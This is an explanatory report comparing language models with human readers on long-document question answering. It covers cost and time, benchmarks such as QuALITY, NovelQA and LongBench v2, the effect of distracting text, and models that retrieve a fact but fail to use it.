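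Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, had a similar curve on an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis found that it wrote 11 times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort and scored 66 rather than 58. Gaining the last point raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

For long documents, the evidence that extra reasoning helps is older and less direct. On LongBench v2, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7% right, while the best model that answered directly got 50.1%. The three best models on AA-LCR in August 2025 were also reasoning models. But GPT-4.1, which does not write out steps, beat two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of extra reasoning.

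Models from late 2026 differ more in time and cost than in score. The next table gives results from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for six of them.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 65 | $26.54 | 41.5 | 198 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 62 | $4.00 | 14.1 | 153 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 | 10.0 | 82 |
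| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 | 37.0 | 145 |
| Beam 1.0 | 18 | $0.28 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 14 | $0.96 | 63.5 | 47 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 3 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra but costs almost seven times as much and takes three times as long. Solar Pro 4 takes the longest and has the lowest score, so a long running time does not indicate a good answer across different models. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's September score in about half the time and, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), at around 15% of the cost.

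A single question about a long text is much cheaper than one of these tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 100,000-token text costs 80 cents to process. An answer of 220 tokens adds less than a cent, but one with 27,000 tokens of reasoning adds $1.08, which is more than the cost of processing the text.

Later questions about the same text cost less because the provider can store the keys and values from the first phase and reuse them. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million reused tokens, or 2 cents for the 100,000-token text. People also save time on later questions. A lawyer who has spent three hours on the shopkeeper's file can answer a second question about it in minutes, so a comparison based on one question per document makes people look slower than they often are at work.

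### From a first answer to a checked one

All of these times stop when the model finishes writing, so they don't include checking the answer. If the shopkeeper plans to withhold rent based on the answer, someone should check it first, which takes as long as a person needs to read the relevant text.

Checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. Suppose the model gives the July rent as 7,840 euros and cites pages 12, 71 and 88. At 500 words a page, a person can read those pages in about six minutes. Reading the model's 27,000 tokens of reasoning instead would take about 85 minutes.

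AA-LCR offers some evidence that people recognize a correct answer more easily than they find one. Individual testers got 40% to 60% of the questions right on the first attempt, but largely agreed with the correct answers when shown them. The result does not show how often they would have caught a plausible wrong answer. Artificial Analysis does not report how long the testers took to review the correct answers.

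The time saved depends on what the person would otherwise have done. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, and the checker catches every error and then does the work from scratch, the expected time is:

T_checked = T_model + T_check + (1 − p) × T_person

Suppose the model takes 3.3 minutes, checking its answer takes 6.3, and the model is right 85% of the time. Someone who would otherwise have spent 189 minutes reading the whole file would need 38 minutes on average. Someone who would otherwise have found the answer in 15 minutes with a text search would still need 12 on average, and the model would save them time only if it were right more than 64% of the time.

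The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the checker catches every error. Someone who reads only the cited pages can confirm what those pages state, but won't find errors caused by pages the model missed. For example, pages 12 and 71 may both support the model's answer of 8,240 euros, but the answer is wrong because the model missed the letter on page 88. To rule out such an omission, the checker has to read the rest of the file, which takes about three hours. Searching for "rent" would be quicker, but it would find the letter only if the letter uses that word.

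## Accuracy on questions about long passages

The human readers in LongBench v2 were all hurried. An earlier test gave the same kind of question to both hurried and careful readers, and the careful readers did far better.

### Forty-five seconds or an hour

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 four-option questions about 381 English texts. Most are science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The 22 question writers, most of whom had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching, earned a bonus for questions that people could answer after reading the text but not after skimming it.

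To find those questions, the researchers gave each question to five readers. The readers saw the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for words, and 5 more seconds to choose. On half of the questions, most of the five readers answered incorrectly. Readers earned 20 cents per correct answer and averaged $1.03 for a set of ten, which is about five correct answers. One question in each set checked whether the reader was making an effort, so accuracy on the real questions was probably a little under 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

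Other people read the whole text and then answered all 20 questions written about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. The researchers based the answer key on these readers' answers and the question writer's, and dropped questions that most of the readers found ambiguous or on which no majority agreed. To keep this filter from inflating the human score, Pang and colleagues recruited three new readers for each of 367 questions. The majority vote of the three matched the key on 93.5% of all these questions and on 89.1% of those the hurried readers had gotten wrong.

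A majority vote is still more accurate than a typical single reader. If each reader is right with probability p and their errors are independent, at least two of three are right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This equals 93.5% when p is about 84.5%. Real readers tend to miss the same questions, so the average individual score was probably between 84.5% and 93.5%.

The best model in 2021 answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, slightly ahead of a single hurried reader but almost 40 points behind three careful ones. The model could not take in a whole text, so a separate program first picked out passages that seemed relevant to the question.

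By 2024, models had nearly closed that gap. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, described ReadAgent, a method that imitates how people remember the gist of a text and look up the details. It needs no extra training and works entirely through prompts to an existing model, in this case Google's PaLM 2-L:

1. The model reads the text in chunks and chooses a natural place to pause in each, such as a change of scene. The text between two pauses becomes a "page".
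2. The model shortens each page to a gist, labeled with the page number.
3. Given a question and all the gists, the model names the pages it needs to see again, usually up to five.
4. The original pages replace their gists, and the model answers.

For the shopkeeper's file, the gist of page 88 might be that the landlord lowered the rent after the tenant gave up a storeroom. The model would then reopen the page to find the amount.

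ReadAgent, using PaLM 2-L, reached about 87% on QuALITY. It did better than PaLM 2-L given the full text, even though the texts fit into the model's context window of 8,000 tokens. This may be because the gists leave out much of the irrelevant text. ReadAgent's score is within the likely range for one careful reader and below the score for three. But Lee and colleagues used QuALITY's development questions, whose answers are public, so some of them may have been in PaLM 2-L's training data.

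### Whole novels

QuALITY's texts are the length of a short story. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses 89 English novels that average more than 200,000 tokens. Most of the people who wrote its 2,305 questions were students of English literature, and they chose novels they already knew. About half of the questions follow templates that the researchers designed after looking for weaknesses in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so the selection is biased against models. A fifth of the questions require counting, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*.

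For the human score, students answered 100 questions about five novels. They had read the novels before but had not written questions about them. They first answered in their own words and then chose among four options, so the first round may have raised their multiple-choice score. In a test of agreement between readers, similar students needed at most two to three hours per novel. Reading an average novel in the set takes about ten hours, so they must have relied heavily on their earlier reading.

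The table shows accuracy in percent. Its last two rows are for models that received the questions without the novel.

| Reader | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| People, 100 questions | 90 | 97 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4 | 46.9 | 71.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 46.0 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20b | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| InternLM2-Chat-7b | 30.9 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4, no novel | 34.3 | 60.9 |
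| Claude 2.1, no novel | 22.4 | 51.8 |

The main text of the paper swaps GPT-4's scores for written and multiple-choice answers, giving 71.8% for written answers. The paper's tables give 46.9%, which fits the researchers' remark that every model did worse without options to choose from. The researchers also call GPT-4 the top performer, but Claude 3 Sonnet got more of the written answers right.

People were 25 points ahead of the best model on multiple choice and 36 points ahead on written answers. GPT-4's context window held only 128,000 tokens, so the researchers cut the ends off longer novels. The missing text can't explain the whole gap, because Claude 2.1, whose window held 200,000 tokens, also did worse when the evidence came after the first 100,000.

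The type of question mattered at least as much. GPT-4's written answers were correct for 64% of questions with the evidence in one place, 33% of multi-hop questions, and 21% of questions about how often something happens.

### Books in the training data

GPT-4 answered many of these questions without the novel. Its written answers were 34.3% correct from memory and 46.9% correct with the text, so it could get almost three quarters of its score without reading anything. The multiple-choice results were similar. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4 scored 36 points above that without the novel and 47 points above it with the novel. Some of the score without the novel may come from sensible guessing, particularly because GPT-4 had also generated the wrong options. But guessing is much harder in written answers, and most of the novels are in the public domain and freely available online.

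NovelQA is an unusual comparison because the human readers, like the models, already knew the books. It is closer to testing two readers who return to a familiar novel than two who read it for the first time. A model's score on a classic is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle the shopkeeper's lease, which was never in any training data.

Newly published novels reduce this problem. In 2024, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues built a test called NoCha from 1,001 pairs of statements, almost all about recent novels. Each pair has one true statement and a similar false one. A reader gets credit only for judging both correctly, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. People scored about 97% on a sample of the pairs, while the best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. None of the models with freely downloadable weights did better than chance. Models did better when a single sentence in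 the book was enough to answer than when the answer depended on the whole book.

The gap of about 41 points on NoCha is wider than either gap on NovelQA, as we would expect if memorized books had helped the models on NovelQA. But NoCha's scoring is also stricter, since one wrong judgment makes the whole pair count as wrong, so memorization may not be the only reason.

For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues asked question writers to avoid famous works or to ask about obscure details in them. They then tested five models without the documents. Four scored 26% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 33.1% without the documents and 50.1% with them. Without them, it did best on questions about single documents (40.0%), perhaps because it had seen some of the novels and reports in training. Memory therefore adds to GPT-4o's score on this test, but much less than it added to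 GPT-4's on NovelQA.

### How LongBench v2 chose its questions

The 503 questions came from 97 students and graduates, who uploaded documents they had read or used themselves. The instructions invited them to "help humans build a moat against AI systems", but the rules excluded some questions that are hard for models. Writers could not ask for counts above ten, because most models failed those questions and the results would not separate good models from bad ones. They also had to avoid simple lookups, which are too easy for models, and questions that need a lot of specialist knowledge.

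GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash then tried each question. If all three got it right, the writer had to make it harder. Questions that at least one model got wrong went to one of 24 expert reviewers, whose answers also provided the human score. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to the writer.

Reviewers rejected 7% of submissions as too easy and 8% for other faults, leaving 85%. If the questions rejected as too easy had been kept and counted as human successes, the human score would have risen from 53.7% to roughly 57%. Model scores would probably have risen too, since questions that people solve so quickly are unlikely to be the hardest for a model.

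Counting "I don't know" as wrong also lowered the human score. Reviewers gave this answer on 8% of the questions. A model that guesses instead gets a quarter of the points on average. When Bai and colleagues gave 25% credit for "I don't know" and for model replies without a valid choice, people scored 55.7% and o1-preview 57.9%, which cut o1-preview's lead from 4 points to about 2. With only 503 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way if the two sets of errors are independent. When the test was released, the best model was therefore roughly level with hurried experts.

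The division into "easy" and "hard" questions is even less suitable for comparing people with models. Bai and colleagues explain on the test's leaderboard that the easy set contains only questions that people answered correctly within ten minutes. The human scores of 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones therefore follow from how the researchers divided the questions. The 52.1% that o1-preview scored on the hard questions doesn't mean that it is twice as good as people at difficult reading.

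### Which tasks favored people

The overall score doesn't show the large differences between tasks. The table compares the reviewers with GPT-4o, the best model at answering directly in 2024, and with Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen3.5 scores come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), in which the Korean company SK Telecom compares its own model, A.X K2, with three others. All scores are percentages.

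| Task | Questions | People, 15 minutes | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 55 | 48.6 | 62.3 |
| Several documents | 125 | 36 | 44.0 | 58.4 |
| Learning from a long text, such as a manual | 81 | 63 | 58.0 | 75.3 |
| Computer code | 50 | 44 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Long conversations | 39 | 79 | 46.2 | 76.9 |
| Tables and networks of facts | 33 | 73 | 51.5 | 60.6 |

In 2024, people led models by the most on long conversations (33 points) and on tables and networks of facts (more than 20 points). One likely reason is that text search works well on this material. A reader can search a conversation for "Shinjuku" to find how long a user has lived in an apartment there, or search for each name in turn to trace a chain of facts. Bai and colleagues offer another explanation, that models had seen far more ordinary documents than long tables during training.

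People did worst where they would have had to read and compare several long texts. They scored 22% on sets of academic papers and 22% on sets of government reports. Both scores are below chance, which is possible because answering "I don't know" earned no points. The government reports have a median length of 89,000 words, so the model's advantage there comes at least partly from speed.

Qwen3.5 has overtaken the human reviewers on four of the six tasks. It trails them by 2 points on conversations, or one question out of 39, and by about 12 points on tables and networks of facts, or four questions out of 33. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another model in SK Telecom's comparison, matches the reviewers on conversations and trails them by only three questions on tables and networks of facts. These two tasks have too few questions to show that people still have a real advantage.

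### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The official leaderboard has no models later than July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 63.3%, almost 10 points above the human reviewers' 53.7%. More recent results come mainly from companies introducing their own models. Alibaba's model page on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, lists 68.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 63.2% for Qwen3.5 and 54.5% for GPT-5.2. All four scores are above the reviewers', though GPT-5.2's is higher by less than one point.

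GPT-5.2's score looks suspiciously low. The corresponding page for a smaller Qwen3.5 model, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B*, lists 56.8% for GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. The test settings or answer format may have lowered GPT-5.2's score. Five of the six models on the second page beat the hurried reviewers, including one with only 27 billion parameters, which scores 60.6%.

SK Telecom tested four open models in 2026 on questions from Bai and colleagues, who describe all of their test data as English. But SK Telecom found Han characters, used to write Chinese and Japanese, in 87 of the 503 questions or their texts. Some were in passages or code comments, and others were in the glossary for a translation task. SK Telecom based its main comparison on the other 416 questions and reported results for all 503 in an appendix.

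| Model | All 503 questions | Filtered set of 416 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8 | 63.2 |
| A.X K2 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| People, 15 minutes | 53.7 | not reported |

The filter moves SK Telecom's own model from third place to second. The percentages imply that A.X K2 got 47 of the 87 removed questions right, while Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 each got 58. SK Telecom discloses this effect, and removing foreign-language material from an English test is reasonable. But the human score of 53.7% covers all 503 questions, so it can't be compared directly with model scores on the filtered set.

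Qwen3.5 scored 63.2% in Alibaba's results and 64.6% in SK Telecom's, a difference of about seven questions for the same model. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean very little. The lead over the reviewers is much larger, at 8 to 11 points for all four models in SK Telecom's results and more than 14 for Gemini 3 Pro. These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

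### Hurried and careful readers

Models clearly outperform hurried readers. On LongBench v2, Gemini 3 Pro would still lead people by more than 12 points if their "I don't know" answers earned the same credit as a guess. On QuALITY, ReadAgent scored 87%, while people given 45 seconds scored roughly 50%.

The comparisons with careful readers are older, and none of them puts a model clearly ahead of people who have read the whole text. On NovelQA and NoCha, people who knew the books scored at least 25 points higher than every model tested in 2024. On QuALITY, the best model result from that year is about what one careful reader would probably score, but lower than the majority vote of three such readers.

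Current models may well have caught up with human readers. The models tested on novels in 2024 had smaller context windows and were not reasoning models. Reasoning models have since overtaken people on two-sentence puzzles, even when people can see the text. GPT-4o also trailed the LongBench v2 reviewers by 33 points on long conversations, a gap that the open models of 2026 have almost closed. But the reviewers had limited time, so this progress does not show how the same models would compare with someone who had read everything.

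The texts in LongBench v2 average 104,000 words, so testing careful readers on it would take about 3,700 hours if one person read the full text for each question.

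## Irrelevant and misleading text

Most of a long text is irrelevant to any one question about it, so answering well also requires ignoring most of the text. How hard this is depends on both the content of the irrelevant text and its length.

### Kinds of distractor

Plain filler, like the fire regulations in the shopkeeper's file, is unrelated to the question. A near-match, like the abandoned draft, shares names, words or subject matter with the evidence. Researchers often call near-matches "hard negatives".

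Several passages can also support a complete but wrong chain of reasoning. Suppose someone misfiled the lease of the shop next door, along with a letter lowering its rent. The two documents are consistent and together give a rent for July 2026, and only the address shows that it is for the wrong shop.

*MUDDLE* (2026) separates the effect of similar text from the effect of more text, using 270 questions that are each about a single document. The model gets that document alone, with two or four others on a similar topic, or with two or four random ones of the same length. The random documents hardly affected GPT-5-mini's performance, and it did slightly but significantly worse with the similar documents than with the random ones.

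### What one attention step predicts

The attention formula suggests why near-matches do more harm. If one relevant token scores Δ higher than each of N distractor tokens, its share of the attention weight is:

a = 1 / (1 + N·e^(−Δ))

Suppose the relevant token scores 10. Against 1,000 filler tokens that score 0, it gets about 96% of the weight, and against 100,000 of them about 18%. Against 100 near-matches that score 8, it gets about 7%, because each near-match takes as much weight as almost 3,000 (e⁸) filler tokens. About 22,000 filler tokens would cut the relevant token's share to half, and so would seven or eight near-matches.

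A modest increase in the gap between the relevant token's attention score and the filler tokens' scores can make up for a lot of filler. With 100 times as many filler tokens, the relevant token keeps its share of attention if the gap grows by ln 100, or about 4.6. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses the same product, N·e^(−Δ), where N is the number of filler tokens and Δ is the gap, to bound how much padding can disturb attention. It notes that a large amount of padding can still matter if the gap is small.

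These percentages do not predict accuracy, because the sketch is much simpler than a real model. Real models repeat the attention step in many heads and layers, so a fact that one head misses can reach the answer through another. The evidence usually covers many tokens, and the values of filler tokens may largely cancel out. Between attention steps, other parts of the model process each token separately. A reasoning model can also copy a fact into its intermediate steps and work from there. But real distractors vary in score, and the highest score tends to rise as the number of distractors grows.

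Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced how irrelevant text enters a model's answer even when the text contains no competing answer. Attention heads that process relations between facts mostly did not attend to the unrelated text, but other heads copied parts of it to the position where the model predicts its next token. Switching off about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the loss caused by the noise. Much of the harm in these cases therefore came from a few heads passing on the wrong content, a mechanism the sketch leaves out.

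The prediction about near-matches has some direct support. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage that also contained decoys. It did worse as the number of decoys grew, and a manual check confirmed that its wrong answers were decoy values. The test ran only ten trials per condition, so it supports the claim that decoys reduce accuracy but doesn't reliably show by how much.

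### Added sentences that people ignored

By 2017, the best question-answering programs were only a few points below people on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Jia and Liang suspected that the programs relied heavily on matching words. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they tested this by adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph.

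To write the misleading sentence, the researchers changed names, numbers and descriptive words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected sentences that conflicted with the true answer. For example, the correct answer to the question of which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII is John Elway. When the researchers added a statement to the paragraph that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading program answered "Jeff Dean".

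The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the reader's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that the reader included. If the reference is "John Elway", answering "Elway" gives P = 1 and R = ½, for a score of 67%.

| Text | 16 programs, average F1 | People, majority of three |
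|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One random misleading sentence added | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| Most damaging of up to five sentences added | 36.4 | 79.5 |

People and programs read the same paragraphs, so their scores are directly comparable. When one random sentence was added, people lost 3.4 points and the programs lost almost 29. The human score in the last row is misleadingly low because it counts the worst result from up to five groups of three people. If each group has a 3% chance of making a careless mistake, there is a 14% chance that at least one of five groups will make one.

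The programs were trained only for this task and are far weaker than current language models. The experiment shows that a program can score nearly as well as people on ordinary text and still have a weakness that people lack, but it cannot show whether current models have that weakness.

### Paragraphs that support a wrong answer

By 2024, distractors that merely share words with the question had largely stopped misleading language models. When Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three open models on an older set of such distractors in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the models' scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers then built distractors that supported a wrong chain of reasoning.

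The researchers used HotpotQA, in which most questions come with ten Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer depends on two of them, and the rest are distractors. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One paragraph names the arena, and another gives its capacity as 3,677. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two new paragraphs. One put the playoff games in a different arena, and the other gave that arena's capacity as 4,500. The new paragraphs replaced existing distractors and were slightly shorter on average, so extra length can't explain the results.

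GPT-3.5's F1 score fell from 77.2 to 52.7, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 did better, with its score falling from 87.1 to 79.9 with two misleading paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. In all of the other four language models except GPT-3.5, misleading paragraphs did more harm when they formed a complete chain than when they did not fit together.

Five people with at least some college education also answered 49 of the questions. They averaged 70.6%, and at least one of the five was right on 95.9% of the questions. A combined score, which gave full credit when more than three people were right and half credit for some split votes, was 84.6%.

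Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the distractors don't affect people, but their test can't show this. None of the five people answered the same questions without the distractors, so there is no baseline for measuring a drop in their scores. They also had an easier task than the models, because they saw only the relevant and misleading sentences and chose from four or five options. But the scoring could lower their results, because reporting a contradiction between the sources counted as a wrong answer. The human scores show that the questions were answerable, but not whether people resist such distractors better than GPT-4.

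### How quickly the loss builds up

Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *Bactrainus*, gave two Llama 3.1 models HotpotQA questions with increasing amounts of text. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Text supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.8 | 41.9 |
| Only the sentences with the evidence | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| The full paragraphs containing them | 72.4 | 79.2 |
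| Those paragraphs and the two most similar distractors | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| All paragraphs, usually ten | 57.2 | 58.6 |

The two most similar distractors each lowered the larger model's score by about 4 points, and the other six each lowered it by about 2. The texts were very short. HotpotQA paragraphs average 96 words in the sample that Bhuiya and colleagues measured, so ten come to about 1,000 words. The larger model led by 5.5 points when it had only the evidence, but by 1.4 when it had all ten paragraphs.

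Selecting the evidence first avoided most of the loss. Barati and colleagues trained smaller models to select the relevant sentences for a 70B model, which they had trained to answer from such sentences. The 70B model scored 89.0 with these selections and 90.0 when given exactly the right sentences. They did not test people under any of these conditions.

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) tested 11 models with far more text, up to about 128,000 words. GPT-4.1 had the best overall score. It scored 88% on SQuAD and 70% on HotpotQA questions, with the relevant passages mixed in with many others. It also answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels correctly.

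All 11 models did badly on a test made almost entirely of near-matches. In a long conversation, a user repeatedly asks for the same thing, such as a riddle about cars, and the model must then reproduce one of the answers, such as the sixth riddle, word for word. The best score was 0.256 out of 1, which measures how closely the output resembles the right text, not the share of riddles the model got right. Mai and Attia used 100 questions per task and report no human scores. Someone with text search could probably find the sixth riddle in minutes, so people may well have done better than the models on this task, but that is a guess.

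### Models from 2026

Newer models seem to handle near-matches in conversations much better. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) used a later version of that test on three Claude models and removed three quarters of the text. When the cuts ignored relevance, the passage the model needed remained in only 26% of cases, and Claude Opus's score dropped by 0.565, so it must have scored at least 0.565 with the full text. When the cuts spared the relevant passage, the score dropped by only 0.06, but it should have risen if the removed text had been badly distracting the model.

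More filler doesn't necessarily lower scores either. On *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about networks of connections described in long texts, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The type of filler, whether essays, code or Wikipedia text, also made little difference. The low scores seem to come more from the questions than from the filler. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports this, since several leading models did well with 128,000 tokens until the tasks became harder.

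Misleading rules in a logic puzzle affect some models more than others. As *QMFOL* (2026) added more of these rules to its puzzles, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 98.1% to 96.4% for GPT-5.4 at high effort, and from 85.9% to 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate check on a smaller model, most of the drop in accuracy came from the content of the rules and very little from the extra length.

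The largest reported losses come from somewhat older models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the original tests, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with an irrelevant chat history and 48.0 with near-matches that a model had written to resemble each question. On one multi-hop test, near-matches cut its score from 87.3 to 37.4.

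These averages make the losses look larger than they are on most of the tests, because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average for Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 80.2 to 57.0 with near-matches. The study's headline loss of up to 80% is for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose ordinary average falls by 45%. They also report that accuracy dropped as models reasoned for longer with distractors present. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since models may also reason for longer on harder questions.

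Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, as when irrelevant text turns five right answers into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found such changes in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when as few as ten tokens of made-up words were added. Longer additions generally increased the effect, but by one measure it leveled off after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5. Such changes matter to someone who needs one reliable answer about a lease, even if they barely affect a model's leaderboard rank.

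Training can reduce the problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered its model's score on a test of factual knowledge by 30% to 40% compared with answering from memory. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the loss to 10%. The choice of distractors also matters in training. *LongTraceRL* (2026) reports an average of 59.0 on long-text tests after training with documents that resembled the evidence, and 55.7 after training with random ones.

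All of these 2026 results compare a model with itself or with other models, so they show when irrelevant text makes a model less accurate, but not whether it affects people more or less than models.

### Retrieving a fact without using it

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer, but people also ask models for judgments. The shopkeeper might ask whether to renew her lease. A model could quote the letter on page 88 correctly when asked about it and still leave the lower rent out of its advice.

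Liu and Liu tested this in *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) with the annual reports of 12 US companies. For each company, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, with exact amounts, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They checked each paragraph against the full report and discarded any risk that would have required changes elsewhere in it. They then put the paragraph into a condensed version of the report and added unrelated accounting and legal text until the input reached 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The information about the company stayed the same, so the extra text gave no reason to change the judgment.

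The influence of the paragraph at length ℓ is:

Use(ℓ) = D(T, ℓ) − ⅕ Σₘ D(Nₘ, ℓ)

T is the text with the risk paragraph, and N₁ to N₅ are copies in which a neutral paragraph of the same length replaces the risk paragraph. D is the model's judgment. For open models, D is the probability that the model advises investors to sell rather than buy or hold. For the main commercial model, whose recommendation probabilities are not available, D is its estimate of the chance that the company defaults within a year.

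Inserting any paragraph can shift a model's output slightly. To measure this noise, Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company at each length and compared the effects. In separate requests, they asked the models directly what the report said about the risk.

The table gives the average influence, in percentage points, when the unrelated text came before the company's information. The last row uses estimated default risk, so its size can't be compared with the other rows.

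| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In texts of 32,000 tokens or more, the risk paragraph influenced Qwen3.5-9B-Base no more than an irrelevant paragraph would have. The model still retrieved the facts correctly for all 12 companies at every length, and it never reported the risk when the text did not contain it.

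Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to nearly certain default. The model's probability of recommending a sale differed by 23 percentage points between the mildest and most severe versions in short texts, but by only 4 at 128,000 tokens. The model still put pairs of risks in the right order 79% of the time, down from 93%, so its ability to rank risks declined much less than its ability to distinguish how serious they were.

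Longer texts weakened the disclosure's influence less in stronger models. Qwen3.5-27B used the disclosure at every length, but its response at 128,000 tokens was only a third of its response at 2,000. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the study, kept about half of its response and 88% of the difference between mild and severe risks. Its response at 128,000 tokens was no longer distinguishable from background noise, but with only 12 companies, the decline from 2,000 tokens was not statistically significant either. The evidence that Qwen3.8-Max has this problem is therefore weak. Liu and Liu tested no Claude or GPT models.

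Weaker models can fail to retrieve the fact itself. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, retrieved the risk for all 12 companies in short texts but for only seven at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. It is harder to explain why the version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training became less inclined to recommend selling when the unrelated text came first, and more inclined when it came last.

In a further experiment, the researchers took 20 complete annual reports and, in each, replaced one of the company's own risk disclosures with neutral text. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure changed Qwen3.5-27B's probability of recommending a sale by 3.7 points on average, although the margin of error just included zero. In the full reports, it made no measurable difference, even though the model retrieved the disclosure in all 20. Full reports contain other information about the company, which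 could justify giving one paragraph less weight. The main experiment rules out that explanation by adding only unrelated text.

Liu and Liu also looked for where the influence was lost inside Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The model's internal representation of the risk stayed about equally clear at the point where it read the paragraph. The information could reach the decision through attention or through layers that compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. Blocking attention to the paragraph removed 44% to 48% of its influence in a short text. Replacing the compressed state with one from a text without the risk removed about 65%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Moving the paragraph closer to the final question did not restore its influence in the longer texts, so distance alone does not explain the loss.

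### Restating the fact before the decision

The researchers then tried several ways to make Qwen3.5-9B-Base use the disclosure. The table shows its influence in percentage points.

| Method | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything, then decide | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Summarize section by section, then decide from the notes | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Repeat the original paragraph before deciding | 0.2 | 1.3 |
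| State the facts about the risk, then decide | 12.6 | 8.5 |

In the successful method, the model first answered a direct question about the risk. The researchers put its answer right before the request for a recommendation and kept the full text available. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure then affected the recommendation in the expected direction for all 12 companies. A restatement the researchers wrote themselves worked about as well. When they inserted the risk into complete annual reports, the method also raised the risk's influence from −0.4 to 4.3 points.

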